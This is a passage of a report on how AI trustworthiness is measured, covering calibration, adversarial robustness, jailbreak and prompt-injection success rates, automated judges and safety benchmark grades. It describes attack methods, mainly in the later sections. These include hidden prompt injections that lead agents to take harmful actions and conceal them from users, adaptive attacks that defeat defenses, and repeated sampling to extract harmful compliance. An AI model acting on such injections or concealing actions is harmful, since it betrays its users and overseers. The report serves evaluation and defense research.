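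Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls for research on estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding any input that causes it. Such a method could cover failures that no search would find. Forecasts also need checking against real use, because the largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

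### Calibration and recalibration

A failure rate is an average, but a driver would rather know whether the camera has read the sign in front of her correctly. Most classifiers assign a probability to the category they choose, which seems to be the information she needs. Researchers call this probability confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 90 percent of the photographs it labels with 90 percent confidence.

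The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the classifier that got 970 of 1,000 photographs right had 99 percent confidence in 800 of them and got 792 of those right. It had 95 percent confidence in the other 200 and got 178 right, or 89 percent. With separate bins for the two groups, the gaps are 0 and 6 percentage points, and the calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points.

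The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 60 percent, and 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. If both kinds of answer are equally common and fall into one wide bin, the calibration error is zero. If they fall into two narrow bins, it is 20 percentage points.

Even a true calibration error of zero does not make confidence useful. A model that always reports 70 percent confidence, and is right 70 percent of the time, has a perfect score, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Another model could report 95 percent for half its answers and 45 percent for the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. It would have the same accuracy and the same perfect score, but a user who double-checked only the low-confidence half would catch 55 of every 60 errors.

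The Brier score does distinguish these two models. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model that always reports 70 percent scores 0.21 and the other about 0.15. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone.

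Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's category scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They choose the temperature that best fits labeled data they kept out of training. If a classifier is choosing between two signs whose scores differ by 4, the standard conversion gives 98 percent confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88 percent. The order of the scores does not change, so the classifier still misreads the same 30 photographs, but its confidence gives the driver a better warning about errors.

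Developers can also use a model's confidence to decide when it should answer at all. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this to language models that judge other answers. The system keeps a judgment only if its uncertainty is low enough, and an exact version of the clean-record calculation gives an upper bound on the error rate among the judgments it keeps. If it keeps its judgments on 300 labeled test cases and all are right, the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent. The bound doesn't cover the cases it declined to judge, which somebody still has to decide.

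### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose the carmaker wants the set to contain the true sign 90 percent of the time. The developers take 999 labeled photographs kept out of training and record the probability the classifier gives the true sign in each. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find that the 900th is 0.2. For a new photograph, the program then returns every sign with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "60", 0.30 to "50" and 0.10 to "80", the program returns "60" and "50".

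The guarantee follows from ranking all 1,000 photographs by the probability the classifier gives to each one's true sign. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being in the top 900, in which case the set includes its true sign. This holds for any classifier, however bad, but a bad one needs longer sets, and a display that offers six possible speed limits would be no use to a driver.

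The 90 percent is also only an average. Suppose a fifth of the signs are dirty, and the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of clean signs but only 70 percent of dirty ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 percent. The carmaker can truthfully advertise that figure, even though the rate is only 70 percent for a driver on a road where all the signs are dirty. Developers can set a separate threshold for dirty signs, but only if they think of dirt beforehand and have enough labeled photographs of dirty signs.

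*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a similar guarantee for language models. For each prompt, it gives a lower bound on how many replies a model can generate before one is unsafe. The bounds hold at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 percent. A developer could add stronger checks for prompts with low bounds.

### Scores named "trust"

Some researchers have used the word "trust" for scores built from a model's confidence. In 2020 Alexander Wong and colleagues proposed "question-answer trust". In its simplest form, this score equals the model's confidence when the answer is right and one minus the confidence when it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence therefore scores 0.1. Calculating the score requires the true answer, so users cannot apply it to a new question whose answer they don't know.

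This score also rewards overconfidence. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If it always reported 100 percent confidence, it would average 0.70. A developer who trained a model to maximize this "trust" score would get one that never reports uncertainty.

*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) proposes a way to score a new answer without knowing the right one. The method starts with a small "student" model and reference answers, which in mathematics and medicine come from a much larger "expert" model. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the student's answer is labeled correct if the reference has the same token in the same position. A program called a calibrator learns from these labels to estimate, from the student's internal state, whether a token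 is typical of the expert, and after training it can do this without the expert.

They combine these estimates with ordinary statistics, such as the student's average token probability, to get 15 indicators per answer. A classifier trained on labeled answers then uses the indicators to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tested this on medical multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, and short programs in BF, a language with eight commands. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so a classifier that approves everything gets 50 percent. The table compares logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with the best of six standard confidence measures.

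| Task and student model | Labeled answers | All 15 indicators | Best standard measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedGemma (4 billion parameters) | 5,978 | 72% | 65% |
| Medicine, Qwen3-8B | 3,207 | 73% | 62% |
| Medicine, Qwen3-0.6B | 3,663 | 84% | 82% |
| Medicine, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1,954 | 66% | 60% |
| BF programs, custom model | 10,000 | 78% | 71% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B, labels from comparison with expert | 6,845 | 65% | 63% |
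| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B, labels from search for first error | 6,845 | 71% | 71% |

Most of the gain seems to come from combining several measures rather than from the new calibrator. In a further test on MedGemma, eight ordinary statistics together reached 72.9 percent, and all 15 indicators reached 72.7 percent. On BF programs, however, where running a program shows whether it is right, the calibrator's indicators added a statistically significant 1.4 points.

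The labels for mathematics are a bigger problem. One language model compared the students' solutions with the expert's and marked 6,453 of the 6,845 as right, while another looked for the first mistake in each solution and marked only 3,452 as right. Ermilova and colleagues consider the stricter labels more reliable, but any score based on them is only as valid as the labels. The token labels are also doubtful, because a correct answer with one extra word at the start could fail to match the expert's at every later position, and the researchers themselves call correctness at the token level ill-defined.

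The method also did badly when the data changed. The researchers trained the classifier on one batch of mathematics problems and tested it on the next. By the stricter labels, 29 percent of the answers in the training batch were right, compared with 72 percent in the test batch. With all 15 indicators, balanced accuracy on the test batch was 50 percent by the stricter labels and 52 percent by the other labels, about the same as guessing. A small neural network did better, with 57 and 78 percent, but these are the best results from all possible combinations of indicators, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

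### Language models' stated confidence

People who use a chatbot rarely see its internal probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Small models' answers are nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Ermilova and colleagues asked their four medical models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers could extract usable ratings for only about 30 to 60 percent of the answers, and they found no strong correlation between the ratings and correctness.

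Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and reported 25 percent each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

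ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 are equal to three decimal places. The stronger evidence is in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking, where models with reasonable accuracy were badly overconfident. A buyer can't infer from a model's accuracy, or from its release date, that its stated confidence means anything. With only 200 questions, and a single person for comparison, the test also says little about how the models would do on medical or legal questions.

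Language models state their confidence badly, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is because they learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, which researchers can read from their internal activity, and that stated confidence depends on a separate and almost unrelated pattern. The researchers substantially reduced the calibration error by adjusting the model's activity so that its statements matched the internal signal. If this works widely, developers could make stated confidence much more useful, although people without access to a model's internals could not make the adjustment themselves. Researchers would still need experiments with people to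 find out whether users act sensibly on the numbers.

### When conditions change

All of these estimates depend on new inputs resembling the test inputs. Suppose the developers calibrate the sign classifier in clear weather, where it is right 97 percent of the time and its confidence is 97 percent. On the mountain route, it gets only 60 percent of signs right in sleet. If its confidence there is still 97 percent, the calibration error in sleet is 37 points. Over the whole route, the error is only 3.7 points, because sleet affects one sign in ten.

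According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, language models' self-assessments also get worse under distribution shift, even where they were informative before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a shift, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make catastrophic failures much more common. In their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts from the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and checked them against the other kinds. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training corrected this, but it needed samples of the attempts the model would face later.

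A larger test of the same kind does not help, because it only measures error under the old conditions more precisely. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or from small trial releases. This is sensible for a haulage company whose trucks drive the same routes every winter, but less so for a chatbot that people use in new ways every month. Developers could also keep labeling a random sample of inputs from actual use and recalibrating, but they would learn of a change only after it had caused some errors.

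An attacker can cause errors even if conditions stay the same. After 1,000 trials without an error, as many as 3 in every 1,000 photographs of stop signs might still make the classifier report a speed limit, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

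## Attack experiments on classifiers, language models and agents

Researchers look for such inputs by attacking the model themselves. To measure the sign classifier's robust accuracy, they first fix a threat model, for example that the attacker may change each color value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A program then searches within that limit for altered versions of the 970 correctly read photographs that the classifier misreads. If the program succeeds on 400 of them, the classifier still reads 570 of the original 1,000 photographs correctly under attack, so its measured robust accuracy is 57 percent.

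In a white-box test, the program uses the model's own arithmetic to work out which small changes would increase the model's error fastest. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times, staying within the permitted range. The search can get stuck, so some of the 570 surviving photographs may have a misread version that the program never found. The 57 percent is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Later attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, because the model will still misread the 400 altered photographs already found.

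*RobustBench*, a guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues to the public leaderboard of the same name, shows that a model can seem more robust under a simple attack than under stronger ones. The model classified 46 of 50 unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It got 29 right (58 percent) after a simple attack and 26 (52 percent) after two stronger ones. Its robust accuracy on the full test set is 59.5 percent, so these 50 images were harder than average.

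An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound, and the two are sometimes close. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64 percent under attack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent, so better attacks could lower its score by at most 0.4 points. But this network classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the leaderboard lists no proven figure for its top models.

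### Broken defenses and the leaderboard

Developers have often overestimated their own defenses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers have regularly broken image defenses from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. A common mistake was to test a defense with an attack that it happened to obstruct. Some defenses, for instance, hide the gradient that an attack follows to find altered images the model misclassifies, but such images remain as common as before. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense, gets around this obstruction.

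Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and two teams may design different ones for the same defense, so researchers also wanted a standard test. One such test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's inventors used it to re-test more than 50 defended models. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original publications in almost all cases. Some defenses gave almost no protection against these attacks. On the leaderboard, three models from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0 and 0.28 percent, although each is about 90 percent accurate on unaltered images.

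RobustBench generally accepts only defenses that AutoAttack can test fairly. For example, it excludes defenses that add randomness, because they often make an attacker's search harder without making the model much more robust. It also invites people to submit stronger attacks, which lowered one model's robust accuracy from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. Another model would have ranked first with 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10 percent, and it now ranks second.

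The table shows the best results in spring 2026. CIFAR-100 is a set of tiny images in 100 categories.

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leaderboard's ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 model classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. The best defended model gets 73.71 percent right under attack. After more than 3,000 papers on the subject, an attacker can still make it fail on more than a quarter of the images, and its accuracy under attack may fall further. For the same permitted change, the network in the earlier table of certified models had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. These are different networks, so the two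 figures aren't upper and lower bounds on one model's robustness, but they show how much more robustness researchers observe than they can prove.

### Adversarial training

The models at the top of the leaderboard owe their robustness mainly to adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training images. In adversarial training, a program first attacks each image, and the model then learns from the altered version with the correct label. Written as a formula, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of

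max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the permitted limit,

where L is the model's error. The program can't find the exact maximum, so it uses the worst change that a short attack turns up. Because the parameters keep changing, it has to repeat the attack throughout training, which makes the training much more expensive.

The method has improved a great deal. A CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent, almost 30 points below the current leader. Part of the gain came from more data. The leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

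Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, and papers about them rarely report how many more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses in accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The robust model did better than its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, by 0.4 points each time.

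These averages show roughly when adversarial training is worthwhile. On the main CIFAR-10 ranking, robust models average 87.5 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 53.4 percent under attack. Their ordinary counterparts would get about 95.1 percent on unaltered images and, if they are like the one on the leaderboard, zero under attack. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the robust models classify more inputs correctly overall when 53.4q > 7.6(1 − q), or when q is above about 12 percent. For a carmaker that expects one altered sign in a million, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if misreading an altered sign did more than about 140,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which might be true of a stop sign. The calculation treats q as fixed, although attackers are more likely to attack a model that they know is easy to fool.

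Robustness to attackers doesn't guarantee robustness to weather. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary model classified 74.4 percent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 percent correctly. They add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of noise, blur and weather. A haulage company with a foggy route would still want the figure for fog.

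Laboratory attacks may also differ from real ones. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues analyzed 323 academic papers from 2013 to 2023 for *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review commissioned by the UK government. They concluded that most academic experiments use unrealistic threat models. Sixty percent of the papers presented white-box attacks, and 25 percent assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most of the research dealt only with image recognition. They found no test of a defense "in the wild", though a handful of studies used realistic testbeds or simulators.

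Security researchers have good reason to assume a powerful attacker, because design secrets tend to leak and a model that survives a white-box attack will also survive the same attacker with less knowledge. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues accept that even purely academic threat models help find the limits of security. But worst-case results don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The carmaker can learn from the leaderboard which of two networks better withstands invisible changes to every pixel, but almost nothing about how often a vandal with stickers will succeed.

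### What an attack success rate estimates

Language models face different attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a phishing website. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read. Researchers call organized attempts to provoke such failures red teaming. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or attack goals that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

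Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. They imagine a team that tries two jailbreaks on the same system and gets success rates of 0.65 for a new one and 0.40 for an existing one. The new one succeeded more often in that experiment, but the team wants to conclude that it is better in general. That conclusion requires the two rates to be estimates of something beyond the experiment, just as survival rates in a drug trial are estimates for future patients.

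An attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by the criteria for success, the distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Researchers must also decide how to combine several tries at one goal. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. For example, if 65 percent of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40 percent of patients on the old drug were alive after three, doctors could not conclude from those figures that the new drug was better, however many patients took part.

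Red teamers make comparisons of this kind. In one published experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, and one success was effectively enough, while the older method had a single final try. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

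They also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They sent 160 requests to the language model Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers very random. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation had scored 88 percent on the same model. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who announces a new jailbreak should probably first show that it works better than repeating the request.

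The choice of goals can also make a measurement less valid. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

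### One try or a hundred

Suppose an erratic chatbot has a 1 percent chance of complying with any harmful request each time someone sends it, while a consistent chatbot always complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and never with the rest. Testers who try each request once will report a success rate of about 1 percent for both. If they try each request 100 times and count it as a success if the chatbot complies at least once, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, for the erratic chatbot but stays at about 1 percent for the consistent one.

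An attacker who wants one particular answer and can keep asking would much prefer the erratic chatbot. *The Great Pretender* (2026), however, counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds, which is a reasonable way to measure how reliably an attack works. With 100 tries per request, the share counted as broken is practically zero for the erratic chatbot and 1 percent for the consistent one, which makes the erratic chatbot look safer.

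Testers can tell these two chatbots apart by sending each request twice. Out of 1,000 requests, about ten will succeed both times with the consistent chatbot, and probably none will with the erratic one. Real models probably fall in between, with some requests more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, and uses it to estimate the risk from many tries. For example, if the chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, they average 1 percent, and about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries. The estimate depends on the curve having the right shape, especially near zero, where a few tries per request reveal very little.

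Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without a jailbreak. None succeeded when sent once. They then collected 100 responses to each request at the software's default settings. A language model acting as judge counted 25 of the 50 requests as successful, and a keyword list counted all 50. The researchers reasonably warn that a single refusal can conceal unsafe behavior that appears when someone asks again, although some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant.

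The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In another of their experiments, one attack led a second by 32 percentage points under the original settings. After they limited both to five responses per request, which also meant changing how the first attack searched, the first trailed by 50 points.

### When the judge is wrong

Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, whereas a photograph of a sign has a correct label. Nguyen and colleagues judged responses with a language model and with a keyword list, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of certain refusal phrases. Their main experiment tested eight attacks on three models. The attack that puts requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight according to the keyword list, 96.0 percent, and the lowest according to the language model, 2.7 percent. When they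 read the final responses from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, so the keyword list was clearly wrong about those. They had no human labels for the rest of the responses, so we can't tell from their study how accurate the language model was.

A formula in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper shows how a judge's mistakes change a success rate. If α is the true rate for single tries, the judge will on average report

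TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. Yet it reports 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. This happens if it recognizes 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures on one system, and the figures for the other are 90 and 30 percent. A buyer would choose the system with the lower rate and gain nothing.

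Figures from a real judge show that the distortion is worst for safe models. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of language models that process audio, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. People considered 186 of them unsafe, and the judge flagged 183 of those. It also flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses. Those 43 all began with a refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. In total, the judge flagged 45 percent of the responses, while people considered 37 percent unsafe. With the same error rates, if a model gave unsafe responses 1 percent of the time, the judge would flag more than 14 percent of its responses.

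These mistakes add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63 percent of requests when each is tried 100 times. A chatbot that never complies with anything harmful would then get the same score as the erratic one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on the output of real attacks, using 6,642 human labels for responses from five kinds of attack on four models. The judges' accuracy often fell close to random guessing, although earlier studies had reported high agreement with people. Attacks that generate many responses and keep the one most likely to count as harmful benefited especially from the judges' mistakes. Another automated judge had already flagged all the labeled responses, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore describes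 the harder cases, which are also the ones that make up a reported success rate.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct a reported rate by solving the formula for α. With *SARSteer*'s figures, a reported rate of 20 percent would become about 7 percent. But error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each kind of attack. Each check requires people to label responses, an expense that automated judges were supposed to avoid.

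### Defenses and agents under sustained attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether defenses for language models would do better than the early image defenses had. They chose 12 recent defenses that work in different ways, such as adding instructions to the prompt or training the model on known attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that used a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose attacks with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, gave them large computing budgets, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

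Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Two defenses against prompt injection had let through as few as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the result. They used different tests for different defenses, so the results can't be used to rank the defenses. But it is hard to see how a buyer could rely on a success rate measured only with attacks older than the defense.

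*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was doing a task for a user, such as checking email, and participants controlled one piece of text that it would read. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. For most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models.

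Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The table shows the results for the models with the lowest and highest attack success rates in the competition.

| Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Success of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 | 45% |

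Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly the more robust of the two, but none of its three figures is a general probability that an attack will work. The 0.5 percent includes every attempt participants made while still learning what worked. A criminal who has found a working text will reuse it, and for Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the researchers replayed them on the same model. The 13 scenarios are a minimum, since more attempts might have broken others. Successes continued at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, even against the more robust models.

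Even the success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, 3.2 percent of all attempts and 12.8 percent of submitted ones succeeded.

The replayed attacks also show why a fixed list of attacks can make a strong model look more robust than it is. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who built a list from Qwen3 VL's failures would therefore have reported a success rate of zero against Claude Opus 4.5, which people broke in 13 scenarios. The replayed attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, but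 this result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro may be more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody in the competition had attacked it directly.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information. The researchers therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and more skillful people with the same information could have done better.

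Neither study measured how much effort a successful attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left this out because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail at all. Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts, but they counted an attempt that an expert spent an hour preparing the same as a beginner's first guess. Researchers could record the hours and money that attackers of a stated skill level spend before their first success at each goal. A defense that takes a professional team a month to break is worth much more to a buyer than one that takes an afternoon, even if attacks on both eventually reach a 90 percent success rate.

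## Benchmarks and combined trustworthiness scores

Attack experiments measure one part of trustworthiness. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers also wants to know how often the chatbot gives false answers, treats groups of people unequally or reveals private data. Researchers have built suites of benchmarks that test many such properties, and some combine the results into a single score or grade.

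### Splitting trustworthiness into dimensions

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) describes how two early benchmark suites for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, divide trustworthiness into dimensions such as privacy and fairness, and most of those dimensions into narrower properties with their own metrics and datasets. DecodingTrust has eight dimensions, three of which are kinds of robustness. TrustLLM has scores for six dimensions, which together contain 31 narrower properties. Both suites score privacy, fairness, robustness and machine ethics, but only TrustLLM has a dimension for truthfulness and only DecodingTrust has one for toxicity.

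Developers had been choosing their own safety tests, so later suites tried to standardize them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. It tests 24 models on five benchmarks that cover six kinds of risk, including fraud and harassment.

The industry association MLCommons turned its benchmark results into grades. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. The chatbot replies once to each prompt, and a group of language models judges whether the reply violates written guidelines. MLCommons keeps 12,000 of the English prompts private for the official test. MLCommons' *The Widening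 Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the benchmark has since grown into a family of benchmarks with 59,624 prompts, and that MLCommons has used it on 109 models.

To calculate the grade, the testers divide the chatbot's violation rate, the percentage of its replies that violate the guidelines, by a reference rate. The reference rate is the higher of the violation rates for the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot with at most half the reference rate gets "Very Good", one with up to 1.5 times the rate gets "Good", one with up to three times gets "Fair", and anything worse gets "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent, regardless of the reference rate.

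MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. The system graded Poor was OLMo, an older model with less safety training, which MLCommons had included as a control. This is some evidence that the benchmark is valid, because the testers expected OLMo to do badly before they graded it.

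An unchanged chatbot can receive a different grade later. If it violates the guidelines in 0.8 percent of its replies and the reference does so in 1 percent, the ratio is 0.8 and the grade is Good. If better open models later lower the reference rate to 0.5 percent, the ratio rises to 1.6 and the grade drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, so that expectations rise as the technology improves, but a buyer who compares grades from different years may pick the less safe chatbot.

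The overall grade also pools the replies from all categories, which can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose each of the 12 categories has 1,000 prompts, and the reference violates the guidelines on 10 prompts in each. A chatbot violates them on 100 prompts about weapons and on none of the others. It has 100 violations in total, compared with the reference's 120, so its overall grade is Good. On weapons alone, it has ten times as many violations as the reference, which is Poor. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could find the weakness.

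Mistakes by the judging models add further uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues report that these models tend to flag safe replies, and that the error band around a score can span several grades. The reference has the same bias, so much of it cancels out in the relative grades. Excellent instead has a fixed limit of 12 violations in 12,000 replies, so the bias doesn't cancel out there. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of safe replies, a chatbot that gave only safe replies would still miss that grade.

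Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another combined score, the Safety Index, on December 1. It draws on five evaluations. A model that refused every request would never give harmful help, so the index also measures how often a model answers harmless requests, and it combines the two rates in an average that gives refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. These omissions make the score easier to defend, but a bank worried about its customers' data would learn nothing about privacy from it.

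The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and open models without any added safety filter. This fairly shows what someone determined to misuse each model could get from it, but a bank would probably run an open model behind a filter. In the AILuminate results, the open model Ministral 8B scored Fair by itself and Good with output moderation. This difference matters to buyers who read that open models do worst, as *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports of a new comparison of how models behave as agents.

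### Adding up the scores

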